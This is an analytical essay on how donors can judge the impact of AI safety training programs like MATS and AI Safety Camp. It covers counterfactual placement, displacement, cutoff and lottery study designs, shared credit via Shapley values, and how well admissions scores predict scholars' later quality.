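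Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published results for any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. LASR Labs, a research program with cohorts of 12 to 16, claims in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no report supporting it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates.

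Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, used AI to collect the findings and then checked each figure by hand. Kidd responded that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those studies may well be better than the public evidence, but other donors can't use them. Kidd also suggested that the camp paid for an outside study because it had trouble raising money, while well-funded programs had little reason to commission one.

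### Which jobs count as a success

An alumnus may also take a job that some donors would count as a failure. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in *Where do AI safety fellows go*, or about 30, worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but not on their safety teams. They may do capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and the training may have helped them get those jobs. The estimate doesn't show how many do capabilities research, because some of the 30 may work in policy or security. It also leaves out alumni who do capabilities research at smaller companies.

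There is also no agreed line between the two kinds of research. Kidd pointed to serious disagreement over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers, has been good or bad for safety. A donor who thinks it has been bad would exclude some of the 80% whom another donor would count.

In 2023, MATS responded to the worry about capabilities by arguing that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. It also said that it recruited people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, and that its stipends were much lower than industry internship pay, which discouraged people who mainly wanted a career in AI. MATS judged that one more median scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers. On that view, even a cohort that produced 1 to 5 capabilities researchers would do far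 more good than harm.

The reply addresses the concern about capabilities better than the concern about additionality. People who already belong to the safety community are less likely to drift into capabilities research, but they would also have been more likely to find a safety job without MATS. Recruiting outside that community would probably lower p₀ and raise the risk that scholars use their training outside safety.

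A donor can include the harm by subtracting it from the gain:

net added researchers per scholar = (p₁ − p₀) − h × k

where k is the share of scholars who do capabilities research because of the program, and h is the harm done by one of them, measured in safety researchers. MATS's ratio of 5 to 10 implies that h is between 0.1 and 0.2. In the example with 15 added researchers per 100 scholars, suppose that k is 4.5%, which assumes the worst about all 30 of Clay's alumni. With h at 0.2, the cost per net added researcher rises from $333,000 to about $355,000. With h at 1, it is $476,000, and if h is above 3.3 the program does more harm than good.

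MATS's ratio was a judgment, based partly on the view that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". That doesn't describe work at a frontier lab well, and a MATS scholar hired by one is probably better than the median capabilities researcher. For the few alumni who end up at these labs, h is therefore likely to be higher than 0.2. It would have to be many times higher to change the verdict on a program with an additionality of 15%, but a smaller increase would be enough for a program with 2%.

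### Whether someone else would have filled the job

A scholar who needed the program to get a safety job may still have taken that job from someone just as good. Thomas-Walters therefore counts a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got the job and the employer would not otherwise have found an equally good candidate. None of the 17 programs has published anything on the second condition. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was a statement by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

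If a share d of the additional placements goes to people who displace someone equally good, the field gains only (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d) researchers per scholar. If d is 50%, the cost per added researcher in the example rises from $333,000 to $667,000.

Several facts suggest that d is substantial for junior researchers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that AI safety organizations lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. This shortage makes hiring extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out. When a lack of supervisors limits the number of jobs, training one more candidate affects who is hired more than how many people are hired. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimated that research programs would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

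But some alumni create jobs instead of taking existing ones. By 2023, three MATS alumni had started teams or organizations, including Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, credits MATS with the organization's existence. Training programs also test candidates, which saves employers time even when they would have found someone eventually. A count of placements misses both effects, and a few founders could outweigh the displacement among all other alumni.

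### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

The best available way to estimate what scholars would have done without a program is to look at applicants who nearly got in. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says programs like its own accept 1–5% of applicants, so each cohort leaves a large group of rejected applicants. MATS made no offer to 393 of the people who reached a test or interview for summer 2026.

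Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would overstate the effect, because the accepted ones were stronger to begin with. A regression discontinuity design addresses this by comparing only applicants close to the admission cutoff. Suppose a program scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone with 80 or more. Applicants who score 79 and 81 are barely different, but only the second gets in. The researcher plots later career outcomes against scores, fits a line on each side of 80, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. If 70% of people just above the cutoff work in safety 18 months later and 55% of those just below it do, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

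Thomas-Walters proposes such a study using the scores programs already hold. The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find both on public profiles and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses. Programs would need either consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data. Thomas-Walters also recommends publishing the analysis plan in advance and having the outcomes classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted.

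Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, between 1980 and 2000. Using a regression discontinuity design, they found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave a similar result. The fellows would therefore have published most of their papers without the fellowship.

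In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) studied whether fellows were more likely to stay in research, a question closer to additionality. They followed people who applied for the same NIH fellowship from 1996 to 2008 and recorded who later won an R01 or equivalent, the NIH's main grant for independent researchers. They dropped the applications with the worst scores, which almost never got funding, and kept 9,276 fellows and 5,000 unsuccessful applicants.

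Heggeness and colleagues found that 20.4% of fellows later won a major grant, compared with 12.2% of applicants who didn't get the fellowship, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. When they matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds, the gap shrank to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, roughly a third to a half of its original size. So even though the applicants were all fairly strong, much of the original gap had causes other than the fellowship.

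The same figures give very different costs depending on whether we count every successful fellow or only those who would not have succeeded without the fellowship. A fellowship cost about $49,000 in 2008. Dividing this by the 20.4% of fellows who later won a major grant gives $240,000 per successful fellow. Dividing it by the fellowship's effect on that percentage gives $1.1 million to $1.9 million per additional successful fellow, about four to eight times as much. The ratio in the invented AI safety example is about five.

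Heggeness and colleagues chose matching because they doubted that a regression discontinuity design was valid for this fellowship. Reviewers score the applications, but NIH staff make the final choice and also consider the training environment and their institute's priorities. About one application in eight received a decision that didn't match its score. If staff tend to pick people who are more promising in ways the score doesn't capture, applicants just above and just below a nominal cutoff are not alike. Matching has a related weakness, since it can only balance applicants on characteristics in the records. Both methods found a positive effect, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an artifact, but its exact size remains uncertain.

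Some fellowships have no measurable effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) compared young Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with unsuccessful applicants. The winners' publications and citations did not increase more, and the winners were no more likely to complete a doctoral dissertation. Combining these results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributes it to winners who were already publishing a lot and would have continued to improve anyway.

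The NIH and Russian results show that a gap between accepted and rejected applicants can shrink by half or more, or vanish, once the comparison is fair. They don't give a value of p₀ for AI safety, because unsuccessful NIH applicants usually had a doctorate already and could often work as postdocs on a mentor's grant, while someone MATS rejects may have no similar position to fall back on.

A cutoff study at MATS would have to compare applicants within each stream, because mentors rank their own applicants. Researchers could compare the last person a mentor made an offer to with the next person on that mentor's list. Thomas-Walters cites evidence that rankings this close contain little information. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers twice, some time apart. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points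 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who did best had at first seemed below average.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that a cutoff study would miss what matters most. In their experience, the best three participants often had more impact than the other twelve combined, and the study would not compare those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. A donor paying for ten more places needs to know the effect near the cutoff, but a funder deciding whether the whole program should exist also needs to know the effect on the top applicants.

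Some rejected applicants enter other programs or reapply, so comparing them with accepted applicants measures what one program adds to a field that already has many. A donor to that program needs this estimate, but it would understate the value of training in general. Competition for jobs makes the comparison overstate how many researchers the program adds. If two equally good applicants want the same job and the program helps the one it accepted get it, the study finds a large effect, but the field has the same number of researchers as it would have had without the program.

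### Lotteries among near-equals

A lottery avoids assuming that people on either side of a cutoff are alike. Mentors would first choose the applicants they were sure of, then name others they considered about equally good, and the program would draw lots among them for the remaining places. Since only chance separates the winners from the losers, any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be a coincidence is an effect of the program.

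The difficulty is getting enough participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80% in the share of people who become researchers, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 138 people in each group. If MATS drew lots for 20 places among 40 applicants in every cohort, it would have enough people after seven cohorts, or a little over two years. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would require about 1,100 people in each group, more than MATS could gather in any reasonable time. Smaller programs would have to pool their data to detect even the larger effect. If a study is too small, finding no effect would not show that the program doesn't work.

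Kidd gave Thomas-Walters's readers several reasons not to randomize admissions. Mentors are volunteers who choose whom to work with, and the best of them would not accept scholars chosen by lot. The most valuable results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and therefore thinks that even one cohort of slightly worse scholars could do lasting damage.

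This is a serious objection to randomizing a whole cohort, but a much weaker one to a lottery for places where the mentor has no clear preference, because the mentor would lose nothing by choosing at random. It doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which would take no mentor's time and leave every cohort unchanged.

An applicant who would have ranked first may feel it is unfair to lose a place by chance. A program can reduce this by announcing the rules in advance and telling applicants who lose the lottery that they had qualified, which would also help them with later applications. A donor who funds extra places could ask for only those places to be assigned by lottery, so that the result applies to the same kind of scholar the donor is paying for.

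## Earlier starts, and credit shared between programs

A program gets no credit for additionality when a scholar would have become a safety researcher anyway, even if it saved that person a year of failed applications and unsupervised work. Kidd raised this objection in January 2024 in reply to the Arb Research study of AI Safety Camp, writing that a large part of MATS's impact came from accelerating people who might still have entered the field but would have taken much longer to become competent.

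Kidd argued that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out on the way, and that training often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few available mentors. In Kidd's view, the realistic alternative for MATS applicants was to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp's main effect was to bring in new researchers and that established researchers gained nothing from it. Eight of the people they surveyed had begun moving into AI safety before the camp and used it to help with the move. The estimate of added researchers leaves out any time those eight saved.

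### What an earlier start is worth

A scholar who would have entered the field anyway, but starts six months sooner, adds half a research year. For a whole cohort, the gain per scholar is

research years added = (p₁ − p₀) × T + p₀ × a

where T is the number of years an added researcher stays in the field, and a is the average time by which the program brings forward the start of someone who would have entered anyway. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of becoming a researcher with and without the program.

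In the earlier example, training 100 scholars for $5 million adds 15 researchers. If those 15 each stay for five years, they contribute 75 research years. If the 65 who would have entered the field anyway each start six months sooner, they contribute another 32.5, and the cost per research year falls from about $67,000 to $47,000.

| In the field without the program (p₀) | Years from added researchers | Years from earlier starts | Cost per year without acceleration | Cost per year with acceleration |
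|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 20 | $25,000 | $22,700 |
| 65% | 75 | 32.5 | $66,700 | $46,500 |
| 75% | 25 | 37.5 | $200,000 | $80,000 |

Earlier starts matter most for programs that select people already close to the field. When p₀ is 75%, earlier starts contribute more than added researchers do. Counting them also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in p₀, because a scholar who turns out not to be an added researcher still counts for half a year.

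Some scholars would have been doing safety research during the program anyway. Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS. 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

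The program can also help people who have already started research improve faster. Suppose a new researcher's output would rise steadily from zero to its full level over two years without the program, or over one year with it. The researcher would lose the equivalent of a full year of work without the program and half a year with it, so the program again adds half a research year.

### When the gain lasts

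The half year is extra only if the person doesn't also leave the field half a year sooner, which depends on why they leave. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes the same distinction for humanity as a whole. Advancing all progress by a year adds a year at the highest level reached if humanity's end comes on a fixed date, but adds nothing if the end also comes a year sooner.

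Suppose a program lets someone start research in July 2027 instead of January 2028. If they would leave at the end of 2031 either way, perhaps because AI systems will do the research by then, they work for four and a half years instead of four. In effect, the program adds the last half year of their career, when they are most experienced. But if they would leave after four years whenever they started, they do the same amount of research six months earlier, which is a benefit to the extent that earlier research is worth more.

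In Forethought's model, bringing the end forward causes a net loss, because a year of life at today's quality disappears and nothing replaces it. In a researcher's career, by contrast, the half year that disappears is one in which the person would have done no safety research.

A shortage of jobs can also offset the benefit of an earlier start. MATS followed up with the 36 scholars in its April to July 2024 funded extension about five months after it ended. Of the 18 who responded, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and 17% (three people) had no paid work. MATS attributed such cases partly to there being fewer safety positions than people who want them. A scholar who is ready six months sooner but then waits five months for a position has gained one month. However, scholars can do research while they wait for a job, since a third of the respondents were working independently.

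### What alumni say about acceleration

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10% of the 72 respondents (about seven people) said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% (about ten) said by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half, the average over all respondents is 1.4 months. Using 1.4 months instead of six in the example above would cut the gain from earlier starts to about 7.5 research years, down from 32.5.

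That calculation probably understates the effect on people who would have become researchers anyway. Most respondents thought their publication might not have happened without MATS, and a paper that would never have existed can't be counted as published earlier. Publication dates are also a poor measure of career progress, because someone could publish no earlier and still find a job a year sooner.

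The larger problem is that alumni have to guess how long the alternative would have taken. A scholar who spent three productive months with a good mentor may find it hard to imagine succeeding without one. Because the whole effect depends on 17 people, even a small bias matters.

Alumni also credit MATS with benefits that affect the field differently. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person productive sooner, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only move that person ahead of another candidate, who then starts later. In that case, the field gains less time than the scholar does.

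ARENA, a technical training course in London, is an example of how much ratings and career outcomes can differ. Participants in its fifth edition were asked whether they agreed that the course had left them significantly better placed to contribute to technical AI safety, and their average rating was 8.9 out of 10. ARENA took this as a sign of career acceleration. Eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time safety work at the end, but most of them already had those offers when they arrived. In the sixth edition, ARENA reported a rating of 8.7 and four confirmed offers. Some participants may have found work sooner because of the course, but the ratings don't measure how many did or how much sooner.

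Start dates would be better evidence. A study could record when applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff first worked full-time in AI safety, then plot the share of each group in the field month by month. The area between the two lines is the number of research years the program adds per scholar. The gap between the lines persists if the program mainly brings in new people, but closes as rejected applicants catch up if it mainly helps people start sooner.

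A single measurement can't distinguish these cases. In the earlier illustration, the gap at the cutoff was 15 percentage points after 18 months. The program adds 0.75 research years per scholar if that gap lasts five years, but about 0.23 if the gap closes after 18 months. Measuring again after three years would help distinguish them.

### People who attend several programs

Many researchers have attended more than one program. One commenter on the Arb Research study, jacquesthibs, had left a job and spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project while also taking an introductory course. The commenter then did two rounds of MATS and received a grant for independent research. An organizer of the camp replied that this account would go into the camp's collection of individual stories. MATS could also count the same person among its alumni in the field.

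In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay found that 139 of the 647 people in the dataset, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done another fellowship before the one that put them in the dataset, and 72 had done another afterwards, which implies that 13 had done both. The true share is probably higher, because people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn, and current participants have had no time to do another.

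Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% went on to another fellowship at a similar level. A commenter replied that a fellowship provides funding and mentorship during a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. On that view, a second fellowship is the second half of a longer course, and a program that reports only the outcomes after the second half takes credit for both halves.

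Organizations can also be counted twice. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, but AI Safety Camp's organizers, quoted by Holton and Yagudin, list two founders and four other jobs at Apollo among their alumni's successes. An Apollo researcher, commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, credited the sixth camp with getting them into the field and thought no other formal program could have replaced it. Both programs may have been necessary for Apollo as it exists today, but a funder who adds up their claimed achievements will count some of the same work twice.

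### Dividing the credit

An invented example shows how the double counting arises. Someone has a 2% chance of becoming a researcher with neither of two programs, 6% with only program A, 15% with only program B, and 30% with both. Together, the programs raise that chance by 28 percentage points.

With B already in place, A raises the chance from 15% to 30% and can claim credit for 15 points. With A already in place, B raises it from 6% to 30% and can claim 24. Each figure is correct as a measure of what would be lost if that program alone disappeared. But they add up to 39 points, 11 more than the programs achieve together, because both include the 11 points that only the combination produces.

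The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It adds the programs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each program with its average contribution. A contributes 4 points when added first and 15 when added second, for an average of 9.5. B contributes 13 points when added first and 24 when added second, for an average of 18.5. These orders are used only for the calculation and don't depend on which program the person attended first.

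| Points added | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect without the other program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Effect given the other program | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Shapley value | 9.5 | 18.5 | 28 |

If program A costs $1,000 per person and program B costs $50,000, putting 100 people through both costs $5.1 million. Counting each program's claim separately gives 39 added researchers at about $131,000 each, when the real figures are 28 researchers at about $182,000 each.

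When each contributor's impact is counted separately, the total can also be too low. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. If one of them hadn't, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Training programs can replace each other in the same way. One MATS scholar told Rocket and colleagues that without MATS they would have done Constellation's concurrent Astra Fellowship, and without that, PhD research. If either program would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though removing both would have changed the outcome.

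The split of credit also depends on which parties the calculation includes. If B works only with both its staff and its mentors, and the mentors count as a separate party, A's Shapley value drops from 9.5 to about 7.7, though A does nothing differently. Employers also have a claim to credit. In Sempere's method, when three equally good and otherwise idle applicants want one job, the organization that created the job gets 75% of the credit and each applicant gets 8.3%. Each added party also doubles the number of combinations. Five programs would require 32 estimates of the chance of becoming a researcher, and nobody has a reliable estimate for even one program.

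### What a donor to one program needs to know

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Sempere also recommends it for making decisions, and gives an example in which two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both gifts, so each donor can claim all 15 units. Donors who maximize counterfactual impact may therefore both choose it, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value credits each donor to the joint project with only 7.5 units, so donors who maximize it would choose the separate projects.

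That is a good argument for deciding together, but it doesn't make the Shapley value the right guide for a donor deciding alone. If the other donor is certain to give to the joint project, a donor who withdraws from it loses 15 units and gains 10, so they do better only if both switch.

If B will run regardless, a donor deciding whether to keep A open should therefore value A at 15 points, the amount that would be lost if it closed. Using the Shapley value of 9.5 would undervalue the grant. A funder choosing whether to pay for both programs or neither should use 28. If B might not run, the donor can weight A's value with and without B by the probability of each. With a 90% chance that B runs, A is worth 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 4 = 13.9 points. This calculation gives 9.5 only when the chance is 50%.

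The difference matters even more when programs can replace each other. If either A or B alone would raise the chance from 2% to 30%, and both together would do no better, each has a Shapley value of 14 points. A donor who relied on that figure would pay for a second program that adds nothing. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit afterward, for instance when a funder wants the effects reported by several programs to add up to the total effect.

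B's existence also doesn't mean that everyone in A will attend it. If 10% of A's participants would get into B whether or not they attended A, then A adds 15 points for those participants, who attend both programs, and 4 points for everyone else, for an average of 5.1.

### Whether careers follow a sequence of stages

Kidd proposed a way to avoid dividing credit between programs. In this model, people first learn about AI safety and become "informed talent". They then become "empowered talent", able to work on solutions and to attract funding or a job. Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it carries out its own stage, including its cost, the time it saves and the mentor time it uses. Funders would give more to whichever stage most limited how many people reached later ones. Kidd placed both MATS and AI Safety Camp in the second stage and thought the first stage was generally much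 cheaper.

Linda Linsefors, an organizer of the camp, rejected this and every other funnel model she had seen. "It's not wrong exactly, but it misses so much," she wrote. In her experience, participants join at all points in their careers. Some attend more than once, and one person who had led a project the previous year returned as a participant in someone else's. She did not see this as moving backwards, because they were lending their experience to a project that could use it. The camp is also part-time and online, so people with jobs can try research without quitting.

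Linsefors also objected that the model makes the programs look like better and worse versions of the same thing. MATS has a few well-known mentors and organizes everything around their limited time. The camp accepts less experienced project leaders, some of whom are still learning to lead, so it can take more people. She agreed with Kidd about what MATS scholars would do without MATS, but said the same assumption was "very much not" right for the camp's participants.

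Holton agreed with Kidd's model, but described MATS as a next step after the camp for many participants, while Kidd had put both programs in the same step. Leech, who had attended the camp, thought it was more comparable to an introductory course than to MATS, because it had once accepted most applicants. Funding the camp according to its stage will be difficult if people who know the programs well can't agree on what that stage is.

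Clay's data give each side some support. Among 218 people from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship before and 15 afterwards, which suggests that MATS tends to come later. At ERA, another research fellowship, 8 had done one before and 17 afterwards. But 79% of those from MATS listed no other fellowship. Even allowing for incomplete profiles, most probably did not go through a series of such programs.

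The useful part of this dispute for a donor to the camp is how many participants go on to a program like MATS. Clay found nine people who had moved directly between the two, while the camp had 249 participants in the editions that Holton and Yagudin surveyed. The counts cover different periods, and LinkedIn misses some people. But even three times as many people would be only about 11% of those participants, so the camp's value depends mostly on what it does for people who never attend MATS.

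## Whether the next scholar is as good as the average one

When a donor pays for more places, the program admits people it would otherwise have turned away. If those people are much weaker than the rest of the cohort, the extra places may be a poor use of money even if each one is cheap.

Readers of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued about this in 2024. The survey asked people with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, to value various goods against one extra technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS, "at the center, not the margin". The 50 usable responses implied a median value of $125,000 per researcher, rounded to $100,000 in the write-up. Yams, commenting as a member of MATS's staff, put this at four to five times the cost of one more place. But a donor would be paying for a marginal graduate rather than the typical one the survey valued,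 and another reader objected that the marginal graduate is worse than the median one.

In reply, yams doubted that the difference was large. MATS staff had often overestimated and underestimated scholars, even after reviewing their research plans. Mentors choose by their own criteria and seldom want the same people, so MATS has no single list from which to pick the next scholar. An extra place also often lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have rejected, and that mentor may want a different kind of scholar.

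A commenter also asked why, in that case, MATS wouldn't replace its worst scholars with better ones, and whether the average would really fall if MATS had half the money. yams conceded that if applicants could be ranked in a single line from best to worst, the marginal scholar might be worth less than 80% of a typical one, and a graduate's value would be three to four times the cost. But yams thought applicants couldn't be ranked this way because mentors' criteria differ. The sixth cohort, in summer 2024, was larger than any before it and, according to mentors, also more skilled.

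With half the money, MATS would presumably cut the places it valued least, and the average quality of its scholars would rise unless MATS's judgment was worthless. Adding mentors doesn't change this, because MATS has to choose among mentors too. According to *MATS mentor selection*, more researchers want to mentor than the program can support, so the next mentor is probably one MATS rated just below those it took. Still, a new mentor's first choice of scholar may be a better researcher than an established mentor's fifth.

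An extra place with one mentor may let in someone who works with a different mentor. Each successful applicant gets a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. If a popular mentor takes one more person, that person may be someone who would otherwise have joined another stream. The other stream's mentor then takes the next person on their own list, and so on, until a place goes to someone who would otherwise have been rejected.

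At the survey's prices, the extra places would have been worth funding even if the added scholars were much weaker than average. If a typical graduate is worth $100,000 and a marginal one 60% as much, the marginal graduate is worth $60,000, more than twice the $20,000 to $25,000 that a MATS place cost in 2024. The drop in quality matters more when a donor compares MATS with other grants. The $100,000 figure is a rounded median of guesses that varied widely.

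### Selection on an imperfect score

The gap between the last scholar admitted and the average one depends on how well selection predicts the quality of scholars' later work and how much that quality varies.

Suppose a program scores every applicant and admits the top 4.3%, which was MATS's acceptance rate in summer 2025. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest admitted score is 1.72 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants, and the average admitted score is 2.12 above it. The last person admitted therefore scores about 0.41 standard deviations below the average admit.

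The expected gap in later quality is smaller than the gap in scores, because the score predicts quality imperfectly. It equals the gap in scores multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.3, the last person admitted is expected to be about 0.12 standard deviations below the average admit in later quality.

A small gap in quality can still mean a large gap in value if the best researchers achieve many times as much as ordinary ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of value is normally distributed, describes this kind of inequality. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, someone one standard deviation above the median in quality would produce about 4.5 times as much value as the median person, and the top tenth of applicants would produce almost 60% of the total.

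The expected value of the last admit, as a share of the average admit's value, is then

p × e^(rσz) ÷ [e^(r²σ²/2) × Φ(rσ − z)]

where p is the share of applicants admitted, z is the cutoff in standard deviations, r is the correlation between score and quality, σ is the spread of value, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For p = 4.3%, z = 1.72, r = 0.3 and σ = 1.5, the result is 82%. With a correlation of 0.7, it is only 60%.

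| Correlation between score and later quality | Expected gap in quality, last admit to average admit | Value of the last admit, compared with the average admit | Average value of the added scholars if the cohort doubles, compared with the original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 standard deviations | 94% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 71% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 60% | 49% |

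The better a program is at picking scholars, the more their average quality falls when it expands. A program that selects almost at random can double in size with little drop in quality, because the people it rejects are nearly as good as those it admits. So MATS can't argue both that its selection is very accurate and that its next hundred scholars would be about as good as its last hundred, unless the applicant pool also improves.

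In the formula, r and σ appear only as a product, so a correlation (r) of 0.3 with a spread (σ) of 1.5 gives the same result as a correlation of 0.9 with a spread of 0.5. Large differences among researchers make the next scholar a bad investment only if the program can also predict those differences.

A more selective program has a smaller gap between its last admit and its average one. If the program admitted 33% of applicants instead of 4.3%, the last admit would be worth only 72% of the average at a correlation of 0.3. High scores are rare, so most people above a very high cutoff are only slightly above it.

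MATS's quoted marginal cost is about 70% of its estimated average cost. If the next scholar is worth 82% of the average one and has the same additionality, a dollar spent on the next place buys about 17% more than the average dollar. At a correlation of 0.7, it buys about 15% less than the average dollar.

### What MATS's selection data show

The best public evidence on how well selection works is MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts, dated May 10. It lists no publisher, but it uses internal application records and mentor ratings and recommends changes to the next admissions round, so it almost certainly comes from someone working for the program. Where its summaries don't match its tables, the figures below follow the tables.

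For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen and grade applications. In the empirical track, which is for experimental work on AI models, the grades were combined into a single score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. About 600 applicants reached the mentors, who then made their own rankings.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the streams and gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering test, designed independently of MATS's grading. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares MATS's grades with the test scores of the 87 people who completed it. The correlation was 0.046, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.174 to 0.263. The correlation for a separate coding test that MATS used was only slightly higher, at 0.147.

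Organizers of an effective altruism fellowship at Yale similarly found that their interview scores did not predict which participants stayed involved with the group. But staying involved is a weak measure of success, since someone may leave a student group to do more important work elsewhere.

Range restriction affects both results. When a program selects people by a score, those admitted have similar scores, and the small differences between them predict little even if the score predicts well among all applicants. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.11 among the 4.3% admitted, and a correlation of 0.7 would shrink to about 0.34. A study would need about 600 scholars to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.11 from zero.

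The 87 people who took the engineering test came from roughly the top quarter of applicants. If nothing else restricted the group, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16, well inside the confidence interval, and one of 0.7 would appear as about 0.44, outside it. So the finding is evidence against a very accurate score but is compatible with a moderately useful one. The test measures engineering under time pressure, so a score that failed to predict test results could still predict good research.

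In the same data, the relationship weakens as the group narrows. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared pairs of applicants, one ranked by at least one mentor and the other ranked by none. Among all applicants to the empirical track, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs. Among those who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the 82% is automatic, because the score itself kept most low scorers from reaching a mentor, and so from being ranked.

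Range restriction also undermines the analysis's most confident recommendation, which is to drop the coding test or give it less weight. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the coding score predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of the scholars. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57 to about 70 people. The analysis calls this finding robust, but a test that screens out weak programmers would look useless among the people admitted, and nobody has rated the applicants it screened out.

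The ratings fit this explanation. In the first two of those cohorts, scholars with higher coding scores received lower ratings for alignment with the program's mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. This is probably because applicants who coded poorly needed another strength to get in, such as strong motivation, while good programmers could get in without one. Selection can create a negative correlation among scholars even if there is none among applicants.

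Combining all the information in an application gives better predictions. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8% of the variation in mentor ratings in the winter 2024–25 cohort, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The 8% is no better than chance. Chance also accounts for part of the two later figures, because those regressions fitted about seven to nine features to fewer than 70 people, and random numbers would have explained about 11–17% of the variation. After adjusting for this, the later figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.5, even among people who had already passed selection.

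Those figures would be higher for applicants as a whole, but they also make the process look better than it is. The regressions use the weights that fit best in hindsight, while MATS had to choose its weights beforehand. The regressions also predict a rating during the program rather than the work done years later, which is what matters.

Mentor ratings are a limited measure of how well scholars will do in later work. Mentors rate scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60–69% of the variation in these four ratings, which suggests that a good general impression raises all of them. That impression may be accurate, but it may also reflect how easy the scholar was to work with or how well the project happened to go.

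Other measures of success correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between reviewers' grades for scholars' research plans and the mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06 over three cohorts. The grades also barely predicted whether a scholar later published anything. If reviewers and mentors who have watched a scholar work agree this little on how good the scholar is, an application form is unlikely to predict it much better.

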